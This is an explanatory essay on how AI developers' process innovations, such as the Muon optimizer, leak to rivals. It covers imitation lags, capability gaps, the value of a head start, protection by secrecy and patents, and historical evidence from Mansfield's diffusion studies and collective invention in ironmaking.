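# Knowledge spillovers and imitation lags in AI developers' process innovations

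## What process innovations are and how they can leak

A process innovation is a better way of making something, whereas a product innovation is a new or better thing to sell. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018*, a handbook for national innovation surveys, distinguishes them by whether the innovation is introduced on the market or used in the firm's own operations. Float glass is an example of a process innovation. Before 1959, manufacturers had to grind and polish both faces of plate glass to remove distortion. Pilkington, a British glassmaker, eliminated this step by floating molten glass on a bath of molten tin, where it settles flat by itself. Customers still bought a flat pane, but it cost less to make.

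Product and process innovations can be hard to tell apart, because one firm's product is often another firm's process. A welding robot is a product for the company that sells it and a process for the car plant that installs it. An AI model can be both for the same firm, when a developer sells the model and its own engineers also use it to write the code that trains the next one.

A new optimizer is one example of a process innovation at an AI developer. Training a model means showing it text, measuring how wrong its predictions are, and adjusting its parameters (the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour) so that its predictions improve slightly. The optimizer is the rule for making these adjustments. For years nearly everyone used AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. In 2024 Keller Jordan and colleagues published Muon, which treats a whole table of parameters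 as one object. If the raw update is a matrix M = UΣVᵀ, Muon applies roughly UVᵀ. This keeps the directions of the update but evens out their strengths, so that a few directions don't dominate learning.

In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, a report from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) used the Muon optimizer to match the results of AdamW with about 52% of the training compute. Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train, test and run models; for training, people usually count it in arithmetic operations. A separate test, *Muon* (2025), found 48–52%. The saving depends on whether one compares the two methods on equal data or equal training time. In the paired comparisons of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon always did better on equal data, but AdamW did better on language models for the same training time, because the standard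 Muon code took up more than half of that time. Writing faster code would presumably reduce this overhead.

The Muon optimizer raises compute efficiency, which is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) starts from money instead and models performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the investment in dollars, f_h converts dollars into operations at current hardware prices, and f_a converts operations into model performance. A better optimizer improves f_a but doesn't change f_h. Know-how about training mostly affects f_a, so f_a matters most here.

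Jordan and colleagues gave Muon away, but developers keep, or try to keep, much of what they know about building models cheaply to themselves. How much of the gain from an innovation like this stays with the developer that finds it, how much reaches rivals and freely downloadable models, and how fast? Economists use the term knowledge spillover for a benefit that one firm gets from another's research without paying for it in full. *The factors that shape a country's ability to benefit from international R&D spillovers* (Foster-McGregor and Mohnen, 2023) follows an older distinction between knowledge spillovers and rent spillovers, which arise when a buyer pays less for an improvement in a product than it is worth. For example, a rival that learns a training trick gets a knowledge spillover, while a customer whose chatbot gets cheaper because training got cheaper gets a rent spillover. Appropriability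 is the degree to which an innovator captures the gain from its innovation.

### What an AI developer can improve

The most visible improvements are algorithms and architectures. An architecture is the layout of the model's internal calculations. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives two examples from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. MLA reduces the memory a model needs for the text it has already read, and GRPO is a method for training a model by trial and error. Ideas like these fit into a few equations, so they are easy to pass on once somebody publishes them or talks.

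Data recipes are harder to see from outside. A recipe specifies which text a model is trained on, in what proportions, how that text is filtered, and how much of it other models write. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that machine-generated data is increasingly important to AI development.

Training infrastructure, the software and hardware that spread one training run over many chips, is another kind of process innovation. The Muon optimizer shows why this knowledge is separate from the mathematics of an optimizer. AdamW updates each parameter separately, so each machine can handle its own slice. Muon needs the full matrix in one place, so Moonshot's engineers had to write a version that gathers the pieces, computes the update, and discards whatever a given machine does not need.

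The research workflow is also a process, and the OECD lists developing products and processes among the business functions in which a firm can innovate. Chan and colleagues divide AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. In automated research, AI systems do this work, ranging from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of AI systems that carry out every step. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses a broader definition that includes any use of AI that speeds up AI research.

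A better workflow differs from a better optimizer in two ways that matter for leakage. It can help researchers find more optimizers, and rivals can learn little about it even by studying a released model closely, because the model carries little trace of how its makers ran their experiments.

### Method and capability

Both the method a developer used to make a model and the model's capabilities can spread to other developers. Here, as in Pilz and colleagues' work, "capabilities" means the problems a model can solve in the real world, as distinct from narrow performance measures such as the error on a test set.

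A rival can match a capability without learning the method behind it, mainly through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. For example, if a developer finds a training method that makes its model much better at mathematics, a rival can collect a large number of that model's worked solutions and train on them. The rival's model may then solve many of the same problems, but this is a one-time gain. The rival still doesn't know what the first developer changed, and training its next model from scratch will cost as much as before.

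An open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, passes on capability even more directly. Whoever downloads it can run it and adapt it, yet the parameters alone reveal little about the data recipe or the experiments that failed along the way. (Developers of such models often publish their methods as well, but that is a second decision.)

Knowledge of an innovation can also spread to groups that lack the resources to use it at the largest scale. A university group can read the Muon papers in an afternoon and understand them completely, but still cannot afford to train a leading model.

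So a rival's model catching up on tests is, by itself, weak evidence that a method leaked. The rival may have distilled the leader's model, bought more compute, or found the same idea on its own. Pilz and colleagues call this last possibility parallel innovation and treat it, along with leaks, as one of the few ways for unpublished advances to spread.

### The three steps of the imitation lag

The imitation lag is the time between a firm's first use of an innovation and a rival's use of it or an equivalent. A single figure for the lag combines quite different delays. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how fast their technical secrets got out. He timed separately when rivals learned of a decision to develop something and when they learned in detail how the new product or process worked. For AI developers, it helps to split the lag into three steps.

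Competitors can learn that something works in as little as a day. When a developer releases a model that does something no earlier model could, or sharply cuts a model's price, every competitor knows that it can be done. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory succeeds, the others put a lot of effort into doing the same. Knowing that something works is valuable because rivals can then tell which experiments are worth funding.

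The rival now has to learn the method from a paper, a new employee, public hints or its own trials. This is hard partly because of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people and routines hold and that is hard to write down. Chan and colleagues mention, for example, that keeping a very large training run on track involves rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Learning the method also takes absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about the field, and a firm gets most of that knowledge by doing its own research.

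The Muon optimizer was published openly, with code, but the published version didn't work well at scale. Moonshot's researchers found that its advantage faded as models and training runs grew. Some parameters became large over long runs, so the researchers added weight decay, which steadily pulls every parameter towards zero. The size of each update also depended on the shape of the matrix, so some parts of the model learned too slowly and others became unstable. They fixed this by rescaling the updates. A team without experience of large training runs might have concluded that Muon was only useful for small models.

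The OECD counts a process as an innovation only when the firm uses it on an ongoing basis, so a successful pilot isn't enough. An AI developer adopting a new method has to test it at its own scale, rebuild its software around it, and then wait for the next big training run, because few would change a basic ingredient halfway through one. Epoch AI notes that even a rival who understood a method perfectly on the day of release would still have to train a new model, and considers three months a plausible figure for the training alone.

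Muon's history up to 2026 shows how unequal these steps can be. The dates come from Moonshot's report, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) and the PyTorch project, which develops a widely used machine-learning library.

| When | What happened | Where this left DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Jordan and colleagues publish Muon with results on small models | Can know that it works, at small scale |
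| February 2025 | Moonshot AI publishes the fixes for larger models, with code | Can know how |
| Later in 2025 | Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, release large models that they trained with Muon | Can see rivals using it |
| 2026 | DeepSeek releases V4, which it trained with Muon | Has put it into use |

After February 2025, DeepSeek no longer had to find out whether Muon worked on larger models, and it had little left to learn about how to make it work. Its own Muon-trained model still came at least ten months later. Doubts about the method may explain some of the delay, but much of it was probably just the interval between large training runs. If a method were secret, learning how to use it would take up more of the delay, and could easily become the longest step.

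The start of the lag is also hard to date, because it begins with the innovator's first use, which outsiders rarely see. CSET reports that leading companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them publicly. Measuring from the public release therefore tends to make the lag look shorter than it was.

### Measuring the distance between leader and follower

The leader is the developer with the most capable models, and a follower is one that trails it. There are two ways to state the distance between them, which people often confuse.

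The calendar lag is the time since the leader had the follower's present capability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), yaroslavvb calculates it as D − T, where D is the release date of the follower's model and T is the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high. The capability gap is the difference between leader and follower on some scale at one moment. By Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months and 8 points in the first five months of 2026.

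Those points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which places models and tests on a single scale and estimates each test's difficulty using models that took several tests. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Only differences between scores are meaningful. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

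If a leader gains about 14 points a year, a follower with a steady six-month lag is about 7 points behind. If the leader's pace doubles and the follower still copies it six months later, the gap grows to about 14 points. A follower can therefore keep the same lag in months while falling further behind in points.

The index may understate the gap between open-weight and leading models. Epoch AI warns that makers of open-weight models seem to tune them harder to public tests, which would inflate their scores, and that leading companies do not always release their best models. The index also measures only capability, so it does not distinguish a follower that learned the leader's method from one that distilled the leader's model.

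### Why the speed matters

The faster process innovations leak to competitors, the less a developer gains from searching for them. Epoch AI notes that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A rival that could copy the resulting innovation without running the experiments would avoid most of that expense, and the innovator would have only the months before the copy to recoup its spending. If copying is slow, or takes nearly as many experiments as the original work, the innovator can gain a lasting lead.

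Safety policy depends on the same delays. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, to appear first in the models of the developers that spend the most on compute, and to reach other actors later. In the meantime, governments and developers can test the models, share what they learn and build defences. The spread of capabilities matters more for safety than the spread of methods, at least at first, because people can misuse a model without knowing how to build one. But a method that spreads lets more developers train such models themselves, with or without safeguards.

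The least settled of these questions is who controls advanced AI. Chan and colleagues warn that automated research could put decisions about AI development into fewer hands, because it needs fewer human researchers. That worry grows if the gains also stay inside the company that makes them. It has become less hypothetical now that METR, an independent evaluator, has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. If rivals pick up the same methods within months, several companies speed up together, which limits how far any one of them can pull ahead but leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

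## How much of the gain from a better process the innovator keeps

A firm that invents a better process profits because its output costs less to produce. While rivals still use the old method, the firm can sell at the going price and keep the saving, or undercut them and sell more. Once rivals copy the method, their costs fall too, competition pushes the price down, and most of the saving passes to customers.

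This gives a simple formula for what the innovation is worth to the firm that found it. Let s be the yearly saving, L the imitation lag in years, and r the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the firm marks down money that arrives later. Adding up the discounted savings until rivals catch up gives

V = s(1 − e^(−rL))/r

A hypothetical developer spends $10 billion a year on compute and finds a training method that does the same work for 20% less, so s is $2 billion a year. With a discount rate of 10% and a lag of six months, V is about $0.98 billion. If nobody ever copied the method, V would be s/r, or $20 billion.

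| Lag until rivals copy | Value to the innovator | Share of the never-copied value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.49 billion | 2.5% |
| 6 months | $0.98 billion | 4.9% |
| 1 year | $1.90 billion | 9.5% |
| 2 years | $3.63 billion | 18% |
| 5 years | $7.87 billion | 39% |
| Never | $20 billion | 100% |

V is also the most the developer should pay for the research. At a six-month lag, a $1.5 billion programme of experiments loses money, even though the method would save that much in nine months. To break even, the programme would need a lag of a little over nine months.

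For short lags, V is close to s × L, so the discount rate hardly matters. Doubling the rate to 20% lowers the six-month value only to $0.95 billion, but it halves the value of a process that is never copied. The dollar figure is therefore less sensitive to the discount rate than the percentage beside it.

The share the developer keeps also depends on how long the method stays useful. The formula treats the saving as permanent, but better methods may replace this one within a few years. If they erode the saving at a continuous rate of 50% a year, adding that 50% to the discount rate accounts for the erosion. The never-copied value then drops to $3.3 billion, while the six-month value drops only to $0.86 billion. The developer now keeps about a quarter of the total instead of a twentieth, mostly because less of the saving remains by the time others copy the method.

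The formula also sets the innovator's gain to zero on the day rivals catch up. That is about right when price competition is fierce. But with only two or three sellers, each may keep part of the saving even after all of them have the method, and rivals rarely catch up on the same day. A developer may also prefer to keep its budget the same and train a more capable model. In that case s is better read as a lower bound, since the developer presumably expects the better model to be worth at least the money it could have saved.

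### Why the gain grows with the firm

The yearly saving grows with the number of units the firm produces, which economists call cost spreading. *Big firms have different incentives*, by Clancy and Dyèvre, gives the example of a process that takes $1 off the cost of each car. The process is worth $10,000 to a firm that expects to sell ten thousand cars and $1 million to a firm that expects to sell a million.

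A small carmaker's size would matter less if it could sell its process to a large one. Cohen and Klepper (1996), in *Firm size and the nature of innovation within industries*, hypothesized that process innovations are harder than product innovations to sell in disembodied form, meaning as bare knowledge licensed to others, and that they lead to less growth. A cheaper way of making an existing product usually adds less to sales than a new product, which can turn a small firm into a large one. The return to process research therefore depends more on the firm's output at the time of the research, so larger firms should put a larger fraction of their research into processes.

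Suppose a rival spends a tenth as much on compute as the developer in the earlier example and finds the same method, with the same 20% saving and six-month lag. Its yearly saving is $0.2 billion, and V is about $98 million. If the research costs $300 million, the larger developer gets back about three times that amount, while the smaller one loses two-thirds of it. The gain from a given percentage saving grows with a developer's compute spending, as it does with a carmaker's output.

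The smaller developer would have trouble licensing the method to the larger one, which would gain ten times as much from it. A buyer can't judge a training trick without seeing it, and after seeing it has little reason to pay. The seller also can't easily check what a licensee runs in its own data centres. Still, firms do license processes. Pilkington, for example, licensed its float glass process to manufacturers around the world. Cohen and Klepper hypothesize only that processes are harder to sell than products.

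The second half of their argument, about growth, fits AI less well. A cheaper training method can give a small developer a much better model for the same money, and a better model attracts customers and investors. The developer might therefore reasonably value a method by the size it hopes to reach. That is risky, though, and a six-month imitation lag gives the developer little time to grow.

The evidence on large firms mostly supports Cohen and Klepper's prediction. Clancy and Dyèvre describe a 2022 study by Liu, Sojli and Tham that used software to classify patents as processes or products from their titles and claims, and human experts agreed with the classifications about 90% of the time. Among American public companies from 1976 to 2020, those with more active process patents than product patents tended to be larger. Davison also found a positive association between firm size and process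 innovation, using a different patent dataset. Patents are an imperfect measure of process innovation because firms often keep processes secret. But a 2018 study by Akcigit and Kerr, also cited by Clancy and Dyèvre, instead used a government survey of research spending from 1979 to 1989 and found that firms with more employees devoted a larger share of that spending to processes. All of these findings are correlations, and larger firms also tend to be older and to sell more mature products, which could push them towards process research regardless of their size.

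### How firms protect a process

A firm can try to lengthen its imitation lag. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed 650 research managers in 130 lines of business in American manufacturing. Each manager rated how effectively six methods protect the competitive advantage of an innovation, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective), with separate ratings for processes and products.

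| Method of protection | Processes | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.11 | 5.41 |
| Moving quickly down the learning curve | 5.02 | 5.09 |
| Sales or service efforts | 4.55 | 5.59 |
| Secrecy | 4.31 | 3.57 |
| Patents to prevent duplication | 3.52 | 4.33 |
| Patents to secure royalty income | 3.31 | 3.75 |

Lead time is the head start from being first, and the learning curve is the fall in costs that comes with production experience. Patents ranked last for protecting processes. Only 3 of the 130 industries rated process patents above 5 for preventing duplication, and these were concrete, primary copper and an industry with a single respondent. Computer makers rated process patents 3.3, semiconductor makers 3.2 and drug companies 4.9.

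The managers' main complaint about patents was that competitors can legally invent around them, a limitation they rated 5.49 out of 7 for processes. They also thought that many new processes weren't patentable. The chapter *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* likewise describes patents as especially ineffective for processes.

Some industries had no good way to protect processes. In 34 of the 130 industries, managers rated none of the six methods above 5 for processes, while the same was true for products in 11. The 34 included drugs, pesticides and organic chemicals, the three industries where product patents worked best. Drug companies can apparently protect a molecule much better than their way of making it.

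These ratings are managers' opinions on a scale with no fixed anchor, and managers in the same industry often disagreed. Levin and colleagues surveyed only firms with publicly traded securities, so their sample has few young start-ups, which may depend more on patents because they have no sales force or factory to rely on instead.

*Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports on a second survey, from 1994, of about 1,500 research laboratories in American manufacturing. Each laboratory reported the share of its recent innovations that each method had protected effectively. For processes, secrecy came first at about 51%, followed by the firm's own manufacturing capabilities at 43%, lead time at 38%, sales and service at 31% and patents at 23%. Clancy and Dyèvre report that laboratories ranked patents as the best protection for processes in only one of 33 sectors,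 and as the worst in 16. For products, laboratories ranked patents best in seven sectors and worst in ten.

Respondents in both surveys rated patents well below secrecy and lead time for protecting processes. In the first survey, managers thought secrecy worked clearly better for processes than for products. In the second, laboratories rated secrecy about the same for both, at roughly 51%, and it ranked first for processes mainly because the other methods were rated lower for processes than for products.

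Secrecy is likely to suit processes because a process stays inside the plant, whereas a firm has to advertise and sell a new product, so any rival can buy one and take it apart to see how it works. Levin and colleagues also asked managers how firms learn about each other's technology, and they rated this reverse engineering at 4.83 for products and 4.07 for processes. A patent, by contrast, requires the firm to publish how the process works, and the managers saw this disclosure as a bigger drawback for processes than for products.

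Secrecy does much less to stop knowledge from spreading through people. Managers rated hiring the innovator's research staff about equally effective for learning about processes (4.02) and products (4.08), and they rated talking to its employees 3.64 for both. They rated doing one's own research the most effective way to learn about a rival's process (4.76), followed by licensing (4.58). An AI developer that keeps its training method secret is in much the same position, because engineers who know the method can leave and other laboratories can find it by experiment.

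Levin and colleagues found that industries that rated lead time highly also tended to rate secrecy and the learning curve highly, while ratings for patents varied separately. This makes sense if secrecy and experience lengthen a head start. Firms protect a process mostly by increasing L in the formula, and few expect a legal right that would make their head start permanent.

### What leakage does to an industry's research

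A short lag is bad for the innovator, but it isn't necessarily bad for progress. Michael Spence set out both sides in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984). In Spence's model, a firm's know-how grows with its own research plus a fraction θ of everyone else's. At θ = 0 nothing leaks, and at θ = 1 everything does. If n identical firms each spend m, each ends up with know-how of

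z = m(1 + θ(n − 1))

To reach a given z, the whole industry has to spend nz/(1 + θ(n − 1)), which falls as θ rises.

Suppose five developers each need know-how that would take $1 billion of experiments to build alone. With no leakage, they spend $5 billion in total, largely on the same experiments. If half of each developer's research reaches the others, each needs to spend about $333 million, and the total falls to about $1.7 billion. With complete leakage, the total is $1 billion. Spence called this saving the efficiency effect.

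Leakage also weakens the incentive to do research. With complete leakage, a developer that spends another dollar on research lowers its rivals' costs as much as its own and gains no advantage over them. Each developer has a reason to wait for the others, so the industry may do less research than it would without leakage, even though each discovery is cheaper. Spence suggested subsidising research where leakage is high, which would restore the incentive while keeping discoveries cheaper.

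Two things weaken the effect of leakage on incentives. A firm that does no research of its own lacks the absorptive capacity to use what leaks. One manager told Levin and colleagues that working out what a competitor had done could also help a firm's research in areas where it wasn't copying anyone. So some leakage can give firms a reason to do their own research, if only to follow what others are doing.

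The type of rival also matters. Ceccagnoli modelled firms that compete by cutting costs and by imitating each other, and estimated the model with data from the 1994 survey. Firms with a larger share of non-innovating rivals invested more in cutting costs, and imitation by their innovating rivals discouraged that investment less. An AI developer that competes mainly with other research-intensive laboratories has few non-innovating rivals, so these results suggest that imitation would discourage its investment more.

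Leakage also helps firms that want to improve on an innovation. Levin and colleagues point to the semiconductor industry of the 1950s and 1960s, where each advance built on earlier ones. They argue that the industry's rapid progress might have been impossible if the law had strongly protected each step.

### Estimates of private and social returns

Economists have tried to measure how much of the benefit from research goes to the firm that pays for it. The private return is the firm's yearly gain as a percentage of what it spent, and the social return is the yearly gain to everyone, including the firm, as a percentage of the same spending.

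The most direct approach is to study innovations one at a time, as Mansfield describes in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*. An innovation that makes a good cheaper to produce shifts its supply curve down. The area between the old and new supply curves, under the demand curve, measures the benefit to society. It includes the resources saved on existing output and the value of the extra output that people buy at the lower price. Mansfield's group then adjusted for the innovator's pricing, the effect on displaced products, and the cost of research that never reached the market.

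| Sample | Median social return | Median private return |
|---|---|---|
| Mansfield's group, 17 innovations | 56% | 25% |
| Nathan Associates, 20 innovations | 70% | 36% |
| Foster Associates, 20 innovations | 99% | 24% |

Most of the innovations in Mansfield's sample were routine, so they are a fair comparison for everyday improvements. But much of the gap between the two columns could be rent spillovers to customers rather than knowledge reaching rivals.

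Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tried to isolate the effect of one firm's research on other firms. That research can help another firm by giving it ideas or hurt it by taking its customers, and the two effects partly cancel in the data. To separate them, they measured two kinds of closeness among American listed companies between 1981 and 2001. Two firms were close in technology if their patents fell into the same classes, and close in the product market if they sold in the same industries. IBM and Intel, for instance, had similar patents but sold mostly in different markets.

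For each firm, the economists then calculated two totals of other firms' research, one weighted by closeness in technology and the other by closeness in product markets. More research by technological neighbours went with higher productivity, more patents and a higher stock-market value, while more research by product-market rivals went with a lower stock-market value. Because a boom in one field could have raised all its firms' research and performance together, they also used changes in federal and state tax credits, which altered the cost of research for reasons unrelated to such booms.

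"Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry" (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) estimates a social return to R&D of about 55% and a private return of about 21%. The private return includes sales that the firm takes from rivals, which are a gain to the firm but not to the economy. The innovator therefore probably keeps a smaller share of the new value than the ratio of 21 to 55 suggests.

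In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) updated the estimates with about three decades of data. Spillovers rose during the digital boom of 1995 to 2004, then returned to roughly their mid-1980s level. The social return was about four times the private one. Both studies suggest that spillovers are large, and the second shows little sign that they are shrinking.

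Applying these averages to a single industry is much harder. The estimates pool drug companies, which patents protect well, with firms that have almost no protection, and Levin and colleagues found that the time needed to copy an innovation varies significantly between industries. The estimates also cover all research, so process work, which is easier to hide, may leak less than the average. The closeness measure relies on patents, so it would miss much of what passes between AI developers that publish papers and hire each other's staff. Finally, the estimates are yearly returns on spending and don't include a lag. A 21% private return could come from a modest saving that lasted ten years or a huge one that lasted six months, and those are very different cases in the formula.

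## How long rivals took to copy new industrial processes

Most of the evidence on how long a head start lasts in manufacturing comes from Edwin Mansfield, who spent nearly three decades measuring how quickly new techniques spread between firms. His estimates range from about a year to more than ten years, mostly because he measured different things. Rivals usually found out about a new process quickly but took much longer to start using it.

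### How soon rivals found out

In Mansfield's 1985 survey, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months on average. They generally knew in detail what it was and how it worked within about a year. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) describes that year as starting when the firm finished development. So if a project takes three years, rivals typically hear of it by the halfway point and know the details about a year after it ends.

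The one-year figure combines products and processes. Processes probably took somewhat longer because they are easier to hide, but the difference may be small, since engineers can take knowledge of either to a new employer. A firm may never learn that its process has leaked, because it can examine a rival's products but can't look inside the rival's plant.

Lags measured from citations are longer. Adams and colleagues collected papers that 110 American universities and 200 research-heavy American firms published between 1981 and 1999, and measured how long later papers took to cite them. When one firm cited another, the most common lag was 3.3 years for papers and 4.8 years for the same firms' patents. Some citations arrive very late, so the average lag is about twice the most common one.

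A citation takes longer to appear than a leak because the citing researcher has to read the paper, do new work, write it up and get it through review. Adams and colleagues found that firms cited their own papers after about 1.8 years, even though their staff didn't have to wait to learn of the work. That leaves roughly 1.5 years for knowledge to pass between firms, and part of that is publication delay, which a firm's own staff can skip. On this reading, the citation data and Mansfield's survey roughly agree.

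The statistical model behind the 3.3 years has an odd feature. It makes the chance of a citation after L years proportional to

e^(−β₁L) × (1 − e^(−β₂L))

The first factor falls as the paper goes out of date, and the second rises as more people learn of it. With the values Adams and colleagues estimated, the curve peaks at about 1/β₁, so the most common lag depends almost entirely on how fast work goes out of date. A field whose papers go out of date quickly will have a short lag even if news of them spreads no faster than in other fields.

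This may also affect the comparison between papers and patents. Adams and colleagues suggest that science spreads faster because scientists earn credit by publishing first, but they allow for other interpretations. Patent citations are also a weaker sign of learning, because examiners and attorneys often choose them. The differences between industries are easier to interpret. A given scientific field took about twice as long to reach the slowest industry as the fastest. It reached industries with large research budgets sooner, as one would expect if doing research builds absorptive capacity.

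### What a copy cost

A rival that has the details of an innovation still has to produce its own version. In 1981, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner measured the cost and time of doing so for 48 new products, using data from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. They counted all the costs of a legal imitation, including plant, equipment and the start of marketing, and measured the time from the start of the imitator's applied research until its version went on sale. According to Mansfield, a copy cost about 65% as much as the original on average and took about 70% as long.

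Individual products varied a lot. For about half of them, copying cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original development. For about half, copying took either less than 40% as long as the original development or longer than it. About one copy in seven cost at least as much as the innovation, often because the innovator had know-how from long experience that no patent disclosed. Rivals had copied only 34 of the 48 products, so the researchers relied on the innovating firms' estimates for the other 14.

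All 48 were products, so these ratios are only a rough guide to processes. But most of the cost of a new product is in working out how to make it and building the means to do so. *Technological Innovation* (Kelly, Kranzberg and colleagues, 1975) includes a cost breakdown that Mansfield prepared from an earlier sample.

| Stage of a new product | Average share of total cost |
|---|---|
| Applied research | 10% |
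| Specifications | 8% |
| Prototype or pilot plant | 29% |
| Tooling and manufacturing facilities | 37% |
| Manufacturing start-up | 9% |
| Marketing start-up | 8% |

An imitator that learned all of the innovator's applied research but nothing else would save only about 10% of the innovator's cost. To get its own cost down to 65% of the innovator's, it would also have to skip the specifications and more than half of the prototype work, or save a similar amount elsewhere. It would still need the factory. A training method for AI models needs no new factory, so a rival that learns one in full could save a larger share of the development cost.

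Patents slowed copying less than one might expect. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products in the sample within four years. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11% overall, about 30% for drugs and 7% for electronics and machinery. Two unpatented products would have been cheaper and quicker to copy if patented, because the firm would have had to disclose information it was keeping secret.

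The 70% figure leaves out any time that passes before the imitator starts. If an innovator takes three years, a typical copy takes 2.1 years. A rival that starts when it hears of the project, 18 months in, would finish about seven months after the innovator, though it might well need longer than 2.1 years because it would be working without the details. A rival that waits until the details leak, a year after the innovator has finished, would end up more than three years behind. Much of the lag therefore depends on whether a rival is willing to start before it knows the details.

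### From knowing to using

Installing new techniques caused the longest delays. *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (Mansfield, 1961) followed twelve important innovations in coal, steel, railways and brewing. Most were large pieces of equipment, such as the continuous mining machine and the continuous wide strip mill for rolling steel, and were process innovations for the firms that bought them.

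According to Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, it took five to ten years on average, and often longer, for half the firms in an industry to begin using an important innovation. Mansfield's later review found that it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to do so. Some firms took decades, while others followed the innovator very quickly.

Mansfield explained the pace with a model in which holdouts are more likely to switch when more firms have already done so. If m of n firms use the technique, then in continuous form

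dm/dt = φ × (m/n) × (n − m)

The solution is an S-shaped (logistic) curve, and φ sets its speed. If a share p of firms has adopted at the start, the time until half of all firms have adopted is ln((1 − p)/p)/φ. For example, if one firm out of 20 has the technique and half have it 7.5 years later, φ is about 0.39 a year. It then takes another 7.5 years to reach 19 firms out of 20. Doubling φ would halve both periods.

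The speed φ was higher for more profitable innovations and lower for those that needed a larger investment. Metcalfe reports that these two factors typically explained about nine-tenths of the variation in speed. A good fit is easier to get with only twelve innovations, but Mansfield found the same general pattern in later studies of other industries.

If rivals take only a short time to copy a process, it is worth roughly its yearly saving times that lag to the firm that found it. If rivals copy the most profitable processes fastest, a process that saves twice as much will be worth less than twice as much to that firm.

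After first using a new technique, a firm can also take years to extend it throughout its operations. Metcalfe cites Mansfield's study of 30 randomly chosen American railways that replaced steam locomotives with diesels. More than 70% took over eight years to complete the switch, and 10% took over 14. Railways that started late tended to switch faster.

Secrecy can't explain much of this, since the diesel locomotive was not a secret. David argues in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness* that adoption would be incomplete even if everyone got all the relevant information instantly and for free. Firms pay different prices for energy and labour, and an expensive machine that saves money only at high volume may never suit a small plant. David also points out that fast progress can delay adoption, because a firm that expects a better machine soon has a reason to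 wait.

These measurements fit together once one looks at when each clock starts and stops.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| A firm decides to develop something | Rivals know about the decision | 12 to 18 months |
| The firm finishes development | Rivals know the details | About a year |
| An imitator begins its own research | Its version goes on sale | 70% of the innovator's time |
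| A firm publishes a paper | Another firm's paper cites it | 3.3 years (most common lag) |
| A firm patents an invention | Another firm's patent cites it | 4.8 years (most common lag) |
| A firm first uses a technique commercially | Half the major firms use it | 5 to 10 years |
| A firm first uses a technique commercially | All the major firms use it | More than 10 years |

A steelmaker could well learn all about a rival's new mill within a year but not build its own until year eight, when its old mill wore out. DeepSeek's adoption of the Muon optimizer followed a similar pattern over a much shorter time.

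### When sharing pays

Some firms didn't try to keep their processes secret. In 1983 the economic historian Robert Allen described how ironmakers in the Cleveland district of north-east England shared what they learned about blast furnaces, a practice he called collective invention. A firm that needed a new furnace would build it a little taller than the last one, then tell others how it performed, in conversation or in papers to engineering societies, and the next builder would start from that design. Between the 1850s and the 1870s, the ironmakers increased the height of their furnaces from about 50 feet to 80 feet or more and the temperature of the air blast from about 600°F to 1,400°F. Both changes cut the fuel needed for each ton of iron.

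A century later, von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, found something similar among American steel minimills, small plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces. Engineers at competing mills regularly traded process know-how. Some mills trained a competitor's workers for free or sent their own people to help it set up unfamiliar equipment. The exchanges were informal, and an engineer who gave help expected help in return. Kelly and colleagues likewise note that proprietary information flows between competitors, under informal norms that limit but do not stop it.

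Von Hippel analysed the trade as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Suppose two mills each have one useful trick. A trick is worth R to a mill if both mills have it, and R + ΔR if only that mill has it.

| What happens | First mill gets | Second mill gets |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shares | R + ΔR | R + ΔR |
| Both share | 2R | 2R |
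| Only the first shares | R | 2R + ΔR |

Let R be what a trick saves a mill, and ΔR the extra profit from being the only mill to have it. Two mills that each know a trick the other lacks both do better by trading when R is larger than ΔR. If a trick saves $400,000 a year and exclusivity adds $100,000, each mill earns $500,000 by keeping quiet and $800,000 by trading. If exclusivity adds $600,000, keeping quiet earns $1 million and trading still earns $800,000. In a single deal, each mill would do best to take the other's trick and give nothing, but engineers who deal with each other for years can stop helping anyone who does that.

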